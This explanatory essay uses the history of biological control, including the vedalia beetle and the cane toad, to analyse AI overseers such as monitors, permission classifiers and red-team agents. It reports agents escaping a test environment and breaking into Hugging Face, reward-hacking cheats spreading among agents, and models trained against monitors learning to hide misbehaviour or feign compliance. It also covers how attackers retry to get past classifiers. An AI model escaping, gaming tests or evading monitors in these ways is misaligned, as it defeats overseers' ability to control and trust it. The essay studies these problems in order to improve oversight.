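# When AI systems police other AI systems: lessons from biological control for arms races, collateral harm and stable oversight

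## AI overseers and biological control: the background

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to watch, test, block or repair other AI systems. An AI system that does this is an overseer, and the system it acts on is its target. A target may be an agent inside the developer's own company or an outside attacker's AI. Targets can change in response to an overseer, and attackers can look for ways past it.

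Farmers and governments have more than a century of experience with a comparable arrangement called biological control. They release a pest's natural enemy, such as a beetle, a wasp or a virus, to suppress the pest. Some releases have kept a pest under control for generations. Others became less effective as the pest became resistant or the natural enemy grew milder, and a few badly harmed wildlife they were not meant to affect. AI oversight has only a short record, so the longer record of biological control is useful to anyone who must design or judge an overseer, as long as they keep the differences between the two cases in mind.

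### Three kinds of overseer

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. A monitor reviews what the agent does and flags or blocks whatever looks wrong. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company uses to monitor its internal agent traffic. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. The layers above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People enter at the last step, the response, and the whole system is designed to let them intervene before an incident escalates.

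Other monitors can block an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In "auto mode", which became the default on several plans in August 2026, a classifier built on a language model decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Everything else goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking; a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, because Anthropic's engineers did not want the agent to talk the classifier into approving an action.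 After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user.

A red-team agent attacks a system on its developer's behalf so that the developer learns of weaknesses before an enemy does. OpenAI's GPT-Red is one example. Such agents automate an older routine, illustrated by a two-week exercise by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that the auto-mode classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the new version caught about half of the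 attacks the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, which means that fixing one weakness can create another. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

An automated cyber defender looks for weaknesses or intrusions in software and networks and helps fix them. *The future is AI vs. AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks has launched a service in which AI models find security flaws and recommend fixes. Some defenders also make the repairs themselves. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI-driven systems found and patched software vulnerabilities automatically. Automatic repair is riskier than recommendation because a wrong patch can break a working system, whereas a wrong recommendation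 wastes some of an engineer's time.

The three kinds overlap. For example, Nvidia's open-source safety platform, announced in September 2026, monitors agents and can also quarantine them.

### Why developers give this work to AI

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring is needed because an agent can do harm by acting wrongly or exceeding its instructions, and it can do more harm when it has more access or its task has higher stakes. Good monitoring detects mistakes, attempted unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies in time for someone or something to step in.

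None of that requires the monitor to be an AI. The reasons for using one are speed and volume. Bomey and Sabin report that hackers and rogue agents now move too fast for humans to respond alone, and that companies have turned to AI to automate threat detection, red-teaming and patching. They add that writing rules for a powerful model is difficult because the writer has to foresee every unusual way it might reach its goal.

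A 2026 case shows how much text an investigation of AI agents can involve. A group of OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators faced about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty years of full-time work to read them. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

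Human attention is also limited. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. To find out how carefully users check these requests, the company commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

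These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. The figures also compare the classifier with people who click through approval prompts, who are easy to outperform. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reads every command with care, handing over to the classifier is arguably a change for the worse. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. METR's analysis agents were also often unreliable, and one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often uncritically adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. So the evidence that people cannot do this work unaided is much stronger than the evidence that AI does it well.

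AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one frontier AI agent now typically monitors another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and reports that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

### How biological control works

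Comparisons between cyber defence and biology usually use the immune system. Nouri, for example, calls defensive AI a digital immune system and likens attackers to pathogens that evolve to evade vaccines. The comparison suits the speed of an automated response, but it is less helpful to somebody deciding whether to deploy an overseer. Biological control is closer to that decision because, unlike an immune system, a control organism is something people choose, test for harm to other species and release on a date they set.

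Biological control projects usually start with a pest that has arrived from elsewhere and left its natural enemies behind. Researchers search the pest's home range for a predator, parasite or disease that attacks it there, bring samples into quarantine, and test what else the candidate will eat or infect. Then they release it. Many releases fail because the newcomers die out. If the population establishes itself, it feeds on the pest, reproduces and spreads. The method is attractive because this requires no further help. It is also dangerous because the releasers can no longer control how the natural enemy breeds and evolves, or where it goes to find food.

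The textbook success of biological control dates from the late 1880s, when the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was ruining California's citrus groves. An American entomologist imported one of its predators, a small ladybird called the vedalia beetle, and within about two years the scale was no longer a serious pest. In the 1940s growers sprayed DDT, which killed the beetles, and the scale came back, showing that the beetles had been keeping its numbers down.

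In a more controlled version of the practice, greenhouse growers buy parasitic wasps and release a fresh batch each season, without expecting the insects to settle. An AI overseer that a company hosts, updates and bills for monthly is arguably closer to the greenhouse wasp than to the vedalia beetle. This is an inference from how the two arrangements work, and it no longer holds once anyone can freely copy and run the overseer.

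### Selection, resistance and coevolution

Selection occurs when some variants persist or spread more than others because of their traits. Resistance is a trait that makes a target less affected by its control agent, whether the trait is inherited by a living thing or trained into an AI model.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 caterpillars, 10 carry a trait that lets them smother the eggs a wasp lays inside them. The wasp kills 90% of ordinary caterpillars but only 50% of resistant ones. After one season, 99 ordinary caterpillars and 5 resistant ones are left, so the resistant share has risen from 1% to about 5%. If every survivor leaves the same number of young, all of its own type, the share rises to 20%, 56% and then 86% over the next three seasons. An identical wasp would then kill about 55% of all caterpillars, down from about 90% four generations earlier, even though no caterpillar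 has learned anything.

If the wasps also vary, those whose eggs can survive the smothering leave more young. Once these wasps are common, smothering protects the caterpillars less, so a different defence may begin to spread. This is coevolution, in which two populations change and each keeps altering the selection on the other. If both sides keep improving, so that this year's wasps would also beat the caterpillars of ten years ago, the result is an arms race. If instead old defences become useful again once wasps are no longer adapted to them, strategies come and go and neither side makes lasting improvements. Biologists call this fluctuating selection. The two can look identical to someone who only watches the current wasps against the current caterpillars.

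The arithmetic for the caterpillars would also hold for versions of a model, or for an attacker's methods, wherever those that get past an overseer persist more than those that do not. Whether a particular overseer creates that condition depends on what people do with its findings.

### Three outcomes to tell apart

An arms race is the outcome people tend to fear most in AI oversight, and the one they most readily assume. It requires both sides to improve, with each side's changes driving the other's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. That trend is worrying, but evidence that targets are becoming harder to monitor is not enough to establish an arms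 race.

Non-target harm is damage to anything other than the target. The notorious biological case is the cane toad, which Australians released to control beetles in sugar cane and which poisons native predators. AI has already caused milder harm of this kind. Bomey and Sabin report that guardrails on American models hindered Hugging Face when it wanted to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had designed its Mythos model to limit its responses to certain cybersecurity requests to prevent misuse, but the limits also affected the victim of an attack, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

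Stable control is a lasting state in which the target stays at a low level even if the target or its natural enemy changes. The vedalia beetle comes close to achieving this. The definition allows the natural enemy to change, as the myxoma virus did after Australians released it against rabbits. The virus became less deadly over time, but how this affected control is a separate question.

An arms race and stable control cannot occur over the same period, but either can come with harm to bystanders. Even if the toads had wiped out the beetles, they would still have poisoned the predators. Evaluating an overseer therefore requires separate judgments of how well it controls its target and how it affects everyone else.

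### Matching the roles, and where they differ

| Role in biological control | Role in AI oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | Overseer | The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode |
| Pest | Target | A coding agent, or an attacker's AI |
| Native species | Bystanders | A user whose harmless command the classifier blocks |
| People who release the control agent | Developers and operators | Anthropic, and a company that turns auto mode on |

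The analogy is weakest in the second row, because farmers would be glad to see a pest vanish, whereas a developer wants to keep using the coding agent and objects only to a small part of what it does. For a monitor, "a low level of the target" therefore has to mean a low rate of misbehaviour while the agent stays in full use. An attacker's AI is much more like a pest.

The scale of the problem is also harder to measure in AI oversight. An ecologist can estimate the number of rabbits in a district without relying on the virus. An AI monitor is often both the control and the main way to measure misbehaviour, so a drop in alarms may mean that agents are behaving better or that they are evading the monitor more often. If the monitor is built from the same family of models as its target, the two may also share blind spots. Hall and Thompson list as an open question whether a model can faithfully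 audit another from the same company.

The most obvious difference is that AI overseers are easier to change or withdraw. Nobody can recall a beetle released for biological control once it is established, but an administrator can turn auto mode off with one setting, and Anthropic needed only a short exercise with Apollo to find weak points in its classifier and strengthen it. An overseer also does not breed, and it changes only when somebody changes it. This should make many of the worst outcomes of biological control avoidable in AI oversight, but not all of them. The developer cannot redesign an attacker's AI, and copies of an open-source overseer stay in use for as long as their owners like. A company that switches its monitor off also goes back to human reviewers, who let through more than 80% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

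Before release, a designer first has to determine whether the overseer will select among its targets at all, then who else it could harm and how many false alarms it will raise. The designer then has to decide how severely it should act, how long its control is likely to last, and whether to train it against an AI attacker. Once the overseer is running, the designer has to measure whether it and its targets are in an arms race, and decide how it fits with the people and other safeguards around it.

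## Checking whether monitoring acts as selection

An overseer that blocks or penalises misbehaviour may select for targets that can evade it, depending on what happens to its verdicts. A designer can usually find this out before release. If the overseer does select for evasion, a good catch rate on the first day is weak evidence about the catch rate a year later. Otherwise, the designer can concentrate on the overseer's accuracy and on harm to bystanders.

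### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates: individuals differ, later generations inherit their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or bodies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI agents meet all three. Agents differ in their algorithms and training data, developers adapt new agents from old ones, and more accurate or cheaper agents tend to replace the rest.

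That argument concerns whether anything at all is selecting among AI systems. A designer has a narrower problem, which is whether this particular overseer is doing so, and four questions cover it:

1. Do targets vary in ways that change the overseer's verdict? With language models the answer is almost always yes, because the same model given the same task twice may act differently.
2. Does anything carry a trait forward? In caterpillars, genes do. In AI the carrier may be a model's weights, a saved prompt, an agent's notes or an attacker's code.
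3. Does the verdict affect which variants persist?
4. How fast can each side change?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the overseer is not causing selection, although users' preferences or the reward for finishing a task may still be. The fourth question is about how much time the designer has.

A rough estimate of that time depends on how heavily a variant is outnumbered at the start and how many times better it does in each round. The logarithm of the first ratio divided by the logarithm of the second gives the number of rounds before the variant makes up half the population. The resistant caterpillars in the earlier example were outnumbered 99 to 1 and survived five times as often, which gives 2.9 seasons, and they became the majority in the third. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, derive a more general version for AI populations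 subject to random shocks. An AI variant outnumbered 999 to 1 but ten times as likely to get past an overseer would need about three rounds, which would take nine months if each round is a quarterly model release but may take less than a minute if each is an attacker's retry.

### Four uses of a verdict

| Use of the verdict | What varies | What carries a trait forward | What the overseer selects |
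|---|---|---|---|
| Logged only | Agents' actions | Nothing that depends on the verdict | Nothing |
| Training reward | Actions a model tries in training | The model's weights | Behaviour that scores well with the overseer |
| Choosing which version ships | Candidate versions | The shipped version and its successors | Versions that pass |
| Blocking attackers who retry | Attack methods | Attackers' notes, code and tools | Methods that get through |

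If an overseer only writes its verdicts to a log, an agent that misbehaves is as likely to run again tomorrow as one that does not, so the overseer selects nothing. This can easily change if an engineer later uses the log to filter training data or a manager brings the alarm rates to a release meeting. The verdicts then start to affect selection, even though nobody decided that they should.

Training is different. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training process adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are the variants, and the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, although the biological parallel is loose because one model changes and no model outbreeds another. If the score includes the overseer's verdict, training favours whatever the overseer approves, including misbehaviour the overseer misses. Experiments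 cited by Lo and Zhao show that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

Developers can also keep the verdict out of training and use it to decide which finished version to release. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives an example in which only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to almost any failing model would let it pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, the post estimates that about 10% of the models that pass will be aligned, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If the developer instead waits until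 training ends, discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the figure is 50%, because out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

The 50% follows from arithmetic, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would turn out. The better odds also require more training, because only 18% of models pass and the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

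Discarding models that fail a test is still selection, and misaligned models that happen to pass still get through. It is milder because a failed model contributes nothing that would help the next one. That advantage shrinks once developers use test results to decide what to try next, which the post concedes is normal practice. It presumably shrinks further if they build each version on the last one that passed. Later versions may then inherit whatever let a misaligned model pass, in which case repeating the same test would reveal little.

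One reader of the post expected the training ideas to succeed or fail together, in which case resampling gains little. The post also acknowledges that if only 1% of models were aligned, and those were twice as likely to pass, discarding failures would raise the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, disputes the clean division between training and testing because ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for testing. That seems right, but the main reason for holding some back still applies, because developers need a measure they have not trained on to assess alignment at all.

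Outside attackers give the clearest case of selection. They vary their methods, learn from the overseer's blocks which ones fail, drop those and keep the ones that work. The developer can't control how methods vary or are passed on, and can only change which ones get through.

Retries can get an attacker past even a good overseer. After Apollo's exercise, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 7% of the synthetic attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that catches one version of an attack will probably catch a close copy, which lowers the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learns from each block could raise them.

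An agent can also retry after an overseer blocks it, as auto mode allows. Whatever it learns from the block normally disappears when the session ends, unless it writes notes that later agents read.

### Why selection needs no intent

None of this requires a target to want to deceive anyone. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives the example of a moth whose wing markings deceive birds. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving them. The markings spread because moths that had them left more descendants.

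Lo and Zhao give the same point a mathematical form. In their model, people evaluate AI systems and cut the replication of those they judge to be self-directed, meaning devoted to their own replication. There are four inherited types, and none of them reasons or plans:

- Self-directed systems keep a share 1 − (1 − ε)π of their normal growth, where π is the penalty and ε is the evaluators' error rate.
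- Compliant systems pay a cost *c* for doing what people want and sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake, which leaves (1 − *c*)(1 − επ).
- "Display" systems remain self-directed but pay a fixed cost to look compliant.
- "Escape" systems pay a fixed cost to replicate outside the channels that people control.

Lo and Zhao assume that compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, with an error rate of 10%. With a penalty of 0.1, self-directed systems grow fastest, at 0.910 of normal growth against 0.891 for compliant ones. With a penalty of 0.3, compliant systems grow faster than display systems, at 0.873 against 0.850. With a penalty of 0.9, errors reduce compliant systems' growth to 0.819, while display systems stay at 0.850. Compliant systems grow fastest only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556.

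If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, compliance is a better strategy than display even at the maximum penalty. If looking compliant takes no more resources than being compliant, compliance is not the better strategy at any penalty. These results suggest that a designer should consider accuracy and how easily a target can look compliant before considering the severity of penalties. The model is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that evaluators never catch a display system. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

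### Traits that spread by copying

An AI agent can pick up a trait from another agent in the middle of a job, with no reproduction and no change to its weights, whereas caterpillars inherit their resistance from their parents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

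When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The reviewer failed to contain the behaviour because the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting that work would stop the spread, though designers could obviously try it.

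Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends heavily on the task.

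The result also depends on the model. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The set-up also made cheating unusually tempting, because honest code could not pass and a teammate's cheat showed a method that worked and seemed to be allowed. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread this way, but much weaker evidence about how often it happens in ordinary work.

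The most useful result for the second of the four questions is that most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat vanished when a fresh agent took over. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A designer who finds no inheritance through training should still check shared folders, team chats and memory files, and should count a log as "logged only" when the agents cannot read it.

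### Unequal stakes and unequal speeds

If an overseer does exert selection, the result depends on how strongly each side responds. Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) that the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. They called this the life-dinner principle, after one of Aesop's fables. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal and may still breed, while a rabbit that loses dies. Slow rabbits therefore disappear faster than slow foxes, so rabbits should tend to be ahead.

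Being hunted does not always bring this advantage. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* applies the idea to parasites, which usually die if they lose, while a host that loses only becomes somewhat less fit. Prey also gain less when predators are rare (the rare-enemy effect). If there are few foxes, most rabbits never meet one, so being fast helps them little. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the principle into equations and found that outcomes do not always follow it. The rare-enemy effect can reverse the result, and predators' success often settles at an intermediate level. The life-dinner principle is a reason to examine what each side stands to lose, but a poor basis for predicting the winner.

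Attack methods are under strong selection because an attacker abandons a blocked method at once, even though the block may waste only a few seconds of the attacker's time. Selection on an AI overseer may be weak even when a missed attack is very expensive for the company, because the overseer changes only if somebody notices the miss and updates it. This is an inference from the biology, and it suggests that attack methods are more like parasites than foxes.

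Attacks are also a rare enemy for the overseer, because most of what it reviews is harmless. Users complain about false alarms every day, but many misses go unnoticed, so a developer who tuned an overseer on complaints alone would be selecting for leniency. Red-team exercises such as Apollo's correct for this by giving the developer misses to learn from, and self-play training does the same more intensively.

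How fast each side adapts depends on how it finds improvements as well as how often it tries. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in a mathematical model. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best variant starts out rare. If learning is effective enough, populations adapt faster when individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, and faster still when individuals can generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Extra variants always help, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, and on hard problems it approaches a ceiling.

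Attackers and developers can both use AI to search in this way, so the third mechanism does not by itself favour either side. In the model, if the evaluation target is wrong, more search brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its measured performance improves. For example, an overseer that developers update every night against a poor test set could get worse quickly while its scores rise.

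A developer who trains both an overseer and the agents it watches controls how fast both change, and can delay a new agent until the overseer is ready. The developer can't delay outside attackers, so the overseer's security against them depends partly on how often it is updated.

Dawkins and Krebs did not expect every arms race to escalate forever. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and thereby keep the other from reaching its own. The two sides may also settle at a mutual optimum, as Dawkins and Krebs suggested for flowers and bees, or cycle endlessly.

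### The dispute over evolvable AI

Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued during 2026 about whether AI is close to evolving in the full Darwinian sense. The dispute began with an April paper in PNAS by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two settings. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments with very simple self-copying programs in ecosystem settings have repeatedly produced cheating and parasitism.

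Their warning about control applies directly to overseers. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the warning by saying that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, as antibiotics do in bacteria, unless the control is perfect. Müller and colleagues don't regard breeding as safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits that left people in control of them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could weaken that control.

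The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in PNAS in July that AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems survive. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the argument, Boudry applies this even to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, since people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents it keeps. Müller and colleagues had objected that open models have many selectors with different aims, some of them hostile. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding, and that dogs became so varied because their breeders wanted different things. But Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild without supervision would be dangerous, as does *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich.

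In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They acknowledge that this is not yet the result of evolution, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem setting and that the stakes justify acting early. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for millennia, and that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving people because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works.

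The four uses of a verdict divide fairly neatly between the two sides. Logging alone favours Boudry's position, because fooling the overseer has no effect on a model's future. Choosing which version to ship also mostly favours it, because people make the choice and can hold a test in reserve, although the point about rare failures limits how much confidence a pass justifies.

Using the verdict as a training reward is harder for Boudry's position to explain. This is a pure breeder setting, with people in charge of every step, but imperfect control can still select for behaviour that evades it. Boudry's argument about stakes concerns deployed models and does not cover training, where passing the overseer affects which behaviour survives. Boudry also observes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, but retraining can only act against the deception that the companies detect.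 A designer therefore has to know how much the selector can detect, as well as who does the selecting.

The case of outside attackers supports Müller and colleagues. Boudry would accurately describe the attackers as breeders with bad intentions, but the defender does not set their selection criteria and cannot stop the breeding. To the overseer, this looks like an ecosystem. This does not mean that the attackers' AI will start reproducing by itself, which is the outcome both sides of the debate fear. Boudry compares the situation to computer viruses, where attack and defence have adapted to each other for decades without a catastrophe.

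Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators cannot use the breeder–ecosystem distinction until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of a deployment:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
- whether it has ways of generating variation
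- what selection pressures act on it, including pressure to evade control
- what access it has to browsers, cloud resources and other systems.

Rana and Singh want the central question to be "Can this system become a lineage?", and they want release decisions to depend on the answer. Their suggested limits include no unsupervised self-deployment and no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing. These limits are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh attach no numbers to any of the five properties, so the measurable thresholds they call for do not exist yet.

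Their most practical proposal is that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records, which trace how prompts, memories, reward models and configurations descend from earlier ones. A team running an overseer could also use such a record to list each place the overseer's verdicts go and who or what acts on them there.

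## Screening for harm to bystanders before release: cane toads and host testing

An overseer can harm bystanders from its first day in use, whether or not it selects among its targets. Biological control carries the same risk, so researchers now test a candidate on other species before release. Researchers often skipped that step in 1935, when the Queensland sugar industry released the cane toad, a large, poisonous toad from Central and South America. People in the field still cite that release as the reason for testing.

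### The case for the toad

Queensland's cane growers were losing crops to native beetles whose larvae eat the roots. The state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations had worked on the problem for decades, mostly by trying chemicals. Growers in Puerto Rico had a similar pest, the white grub, the larva of the May beetle. They imported cane toads in the early 1920s, and within about ten years the grubs had become scarce.

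The evidence from Puerto Rico was better than the toad's later reputation suggests. In 1931 Raquel Dexter examined the stomachs of 300 toads from 18 places. George Wolcott, an entomologist at the island's experiment station, reported in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now* that scarab beetles, the family that includes the May beetle, made up 43.3% of the food by bulk. In 1934 he reported in *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* that growers on the south coast could now let cane regrow from its old roots, which had been impossible when grubs were abundant. Wolcott gave the toad almost all the credit but acknowledged that growers had also changed their varieties of cane.

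Later writers were less sure that the toad had controlled the beetles. González-Orellana, in *Of Toads and May beetles*, reports a 1984 argument by W. J. Freeland that extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936 had reduced the beetles, and adds that there are too few data to evaluate the toad's effect. Gallardo-Covas (2017), in *Biological control of insect pests in Puerto Rico*, still rates the toad as very effective there. But even Wolcott, who had championed the toad, came to think its success was temporary. In the early 1950s he wrote in *Biological Control of the Pustule Scale in Puerto Rico* that control had been total for 12 to 15 years. Queensland decided to introduce the toad during that period. By Wolcott's account, control failed after the toads had eaten most of their prey and millions of them had starved. The insects then recovered, and growers needed insecticides.

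Hawaii's experience with the toad added less evidence than it seemed to. Dexter presented the stomach study at a sugar technologists' congress in 1932, and an entomologist from Hawaii was impressed enough to take toads home. A Queensland delegate heard about the toad at the same congress and reported its apparent success. By 1935, Hawaii therefore had only three years of experience with the toad, and had introduced it because of the same paper that impressed the Australians.

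In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at the Bureau, collected 102 toads from lawns in Honolulu. Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad* records that 101 survived the voyage and laid eggs about a week after reaching their pen. In August Mungomery and a colleague released 2,400 toads around Gordonvale, near Cairns. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, nobody had studied how the toads might affect the environment, and the Bureau had not determined whether they would eat Queensland's cane beetles, which were different species from those in Puerto Rico.

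Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus" and persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. Queensland's government and several newspapers supported releasing the toad, and in 1936 the prime minister lifted the ban.

Nigel Turvey points out in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed* that experts supported the cane toad's release, which had a published paper behind it, international peer review, quarantine approval and the endorsement of Australia's national science body. Turvey blames the consensus for discouraging questions. That is fair, but more debate would have helped only if it had led to an experiment. Offering toads to a few captive native predators would probably have revealed the main danger in an afternoon.

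### Why the beetles survived

The toads thrived and the beetles remained a pest. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not increase significantly after the releases. The beetles come down to lay their eggs, as Richard Shine's research team notes in *Debunking myths about cane toad impact* (Cane Toads in Oz). The toads therefore presumably ate some of them, although a popular explanation for the failure is that the beetles fly and toads don't.

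Shine and colleagues suggest that the toads also killed animals that were already eating the beetles, by eating predatory ants and poisoning monitor lizards (goannas). Native rodents, which eat sugar cane, can also eat toads safely, so they gained a new food while fewer goannas hunted them. The explanation fits what biologists know about each species, but it is a reconstruction made 85 years after the toads' release, and Shine and colleagues say only that these losses "likely" outweighed the benefit.

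### Harm to native predators

Cane toads release a poison that affects the heart when they are threatened. Most Australian predators did not evolve alongside toads, and many die within minutes of trying to eat one. *Population level declines in Australian predators* (2009) compared lizard numbers at two northern sites before and after toads arrived. Yellow-spotted monitors fell by 83–96%, Mitchell's water monitors by 71–97% and Mertens' water monitors by 87–93%. Numbers of Gilbert's dragon, a smaller lizard, rose by 23–26%, perhaps because fewer monitors were left to eat it.

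That work found no significant decline in freshwater crocodiles, but other surveys did. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) cites declines of 65%, 70% and 77% in different populations. On the Daly River, daytime counts early in the dry season showed no effect of the toads, while night counts later in the season showed a rapid 64% decline. The toads had mostly killed small crocodiles, which observers are less likely to see by day. Surveys can easily miss side effects if they are done at the wrong time or count the wrong individuals.

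Cane toads did little harm to some species. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, surveyed 45 sites and found that toads had little effect on the abundance of lace monitors, a close relative of the yellow-spotted monitor. *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, found that none of the main native frog species there was less common at the end than at the start. Biologists know of no species that the toad has driven to extinction.

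Turvey dates the first survey of the toad's effects on native animals to 1975, forty years after the release. By then nobody could have removed the toads. *New Weapons in the Toad Toolkit* (Tingley, Capon and Shine, 2017) reports that governments spent more than $20 million on the toads between 1986 and 2009, and the toads kept spreading.

### How the toads and the predators changed

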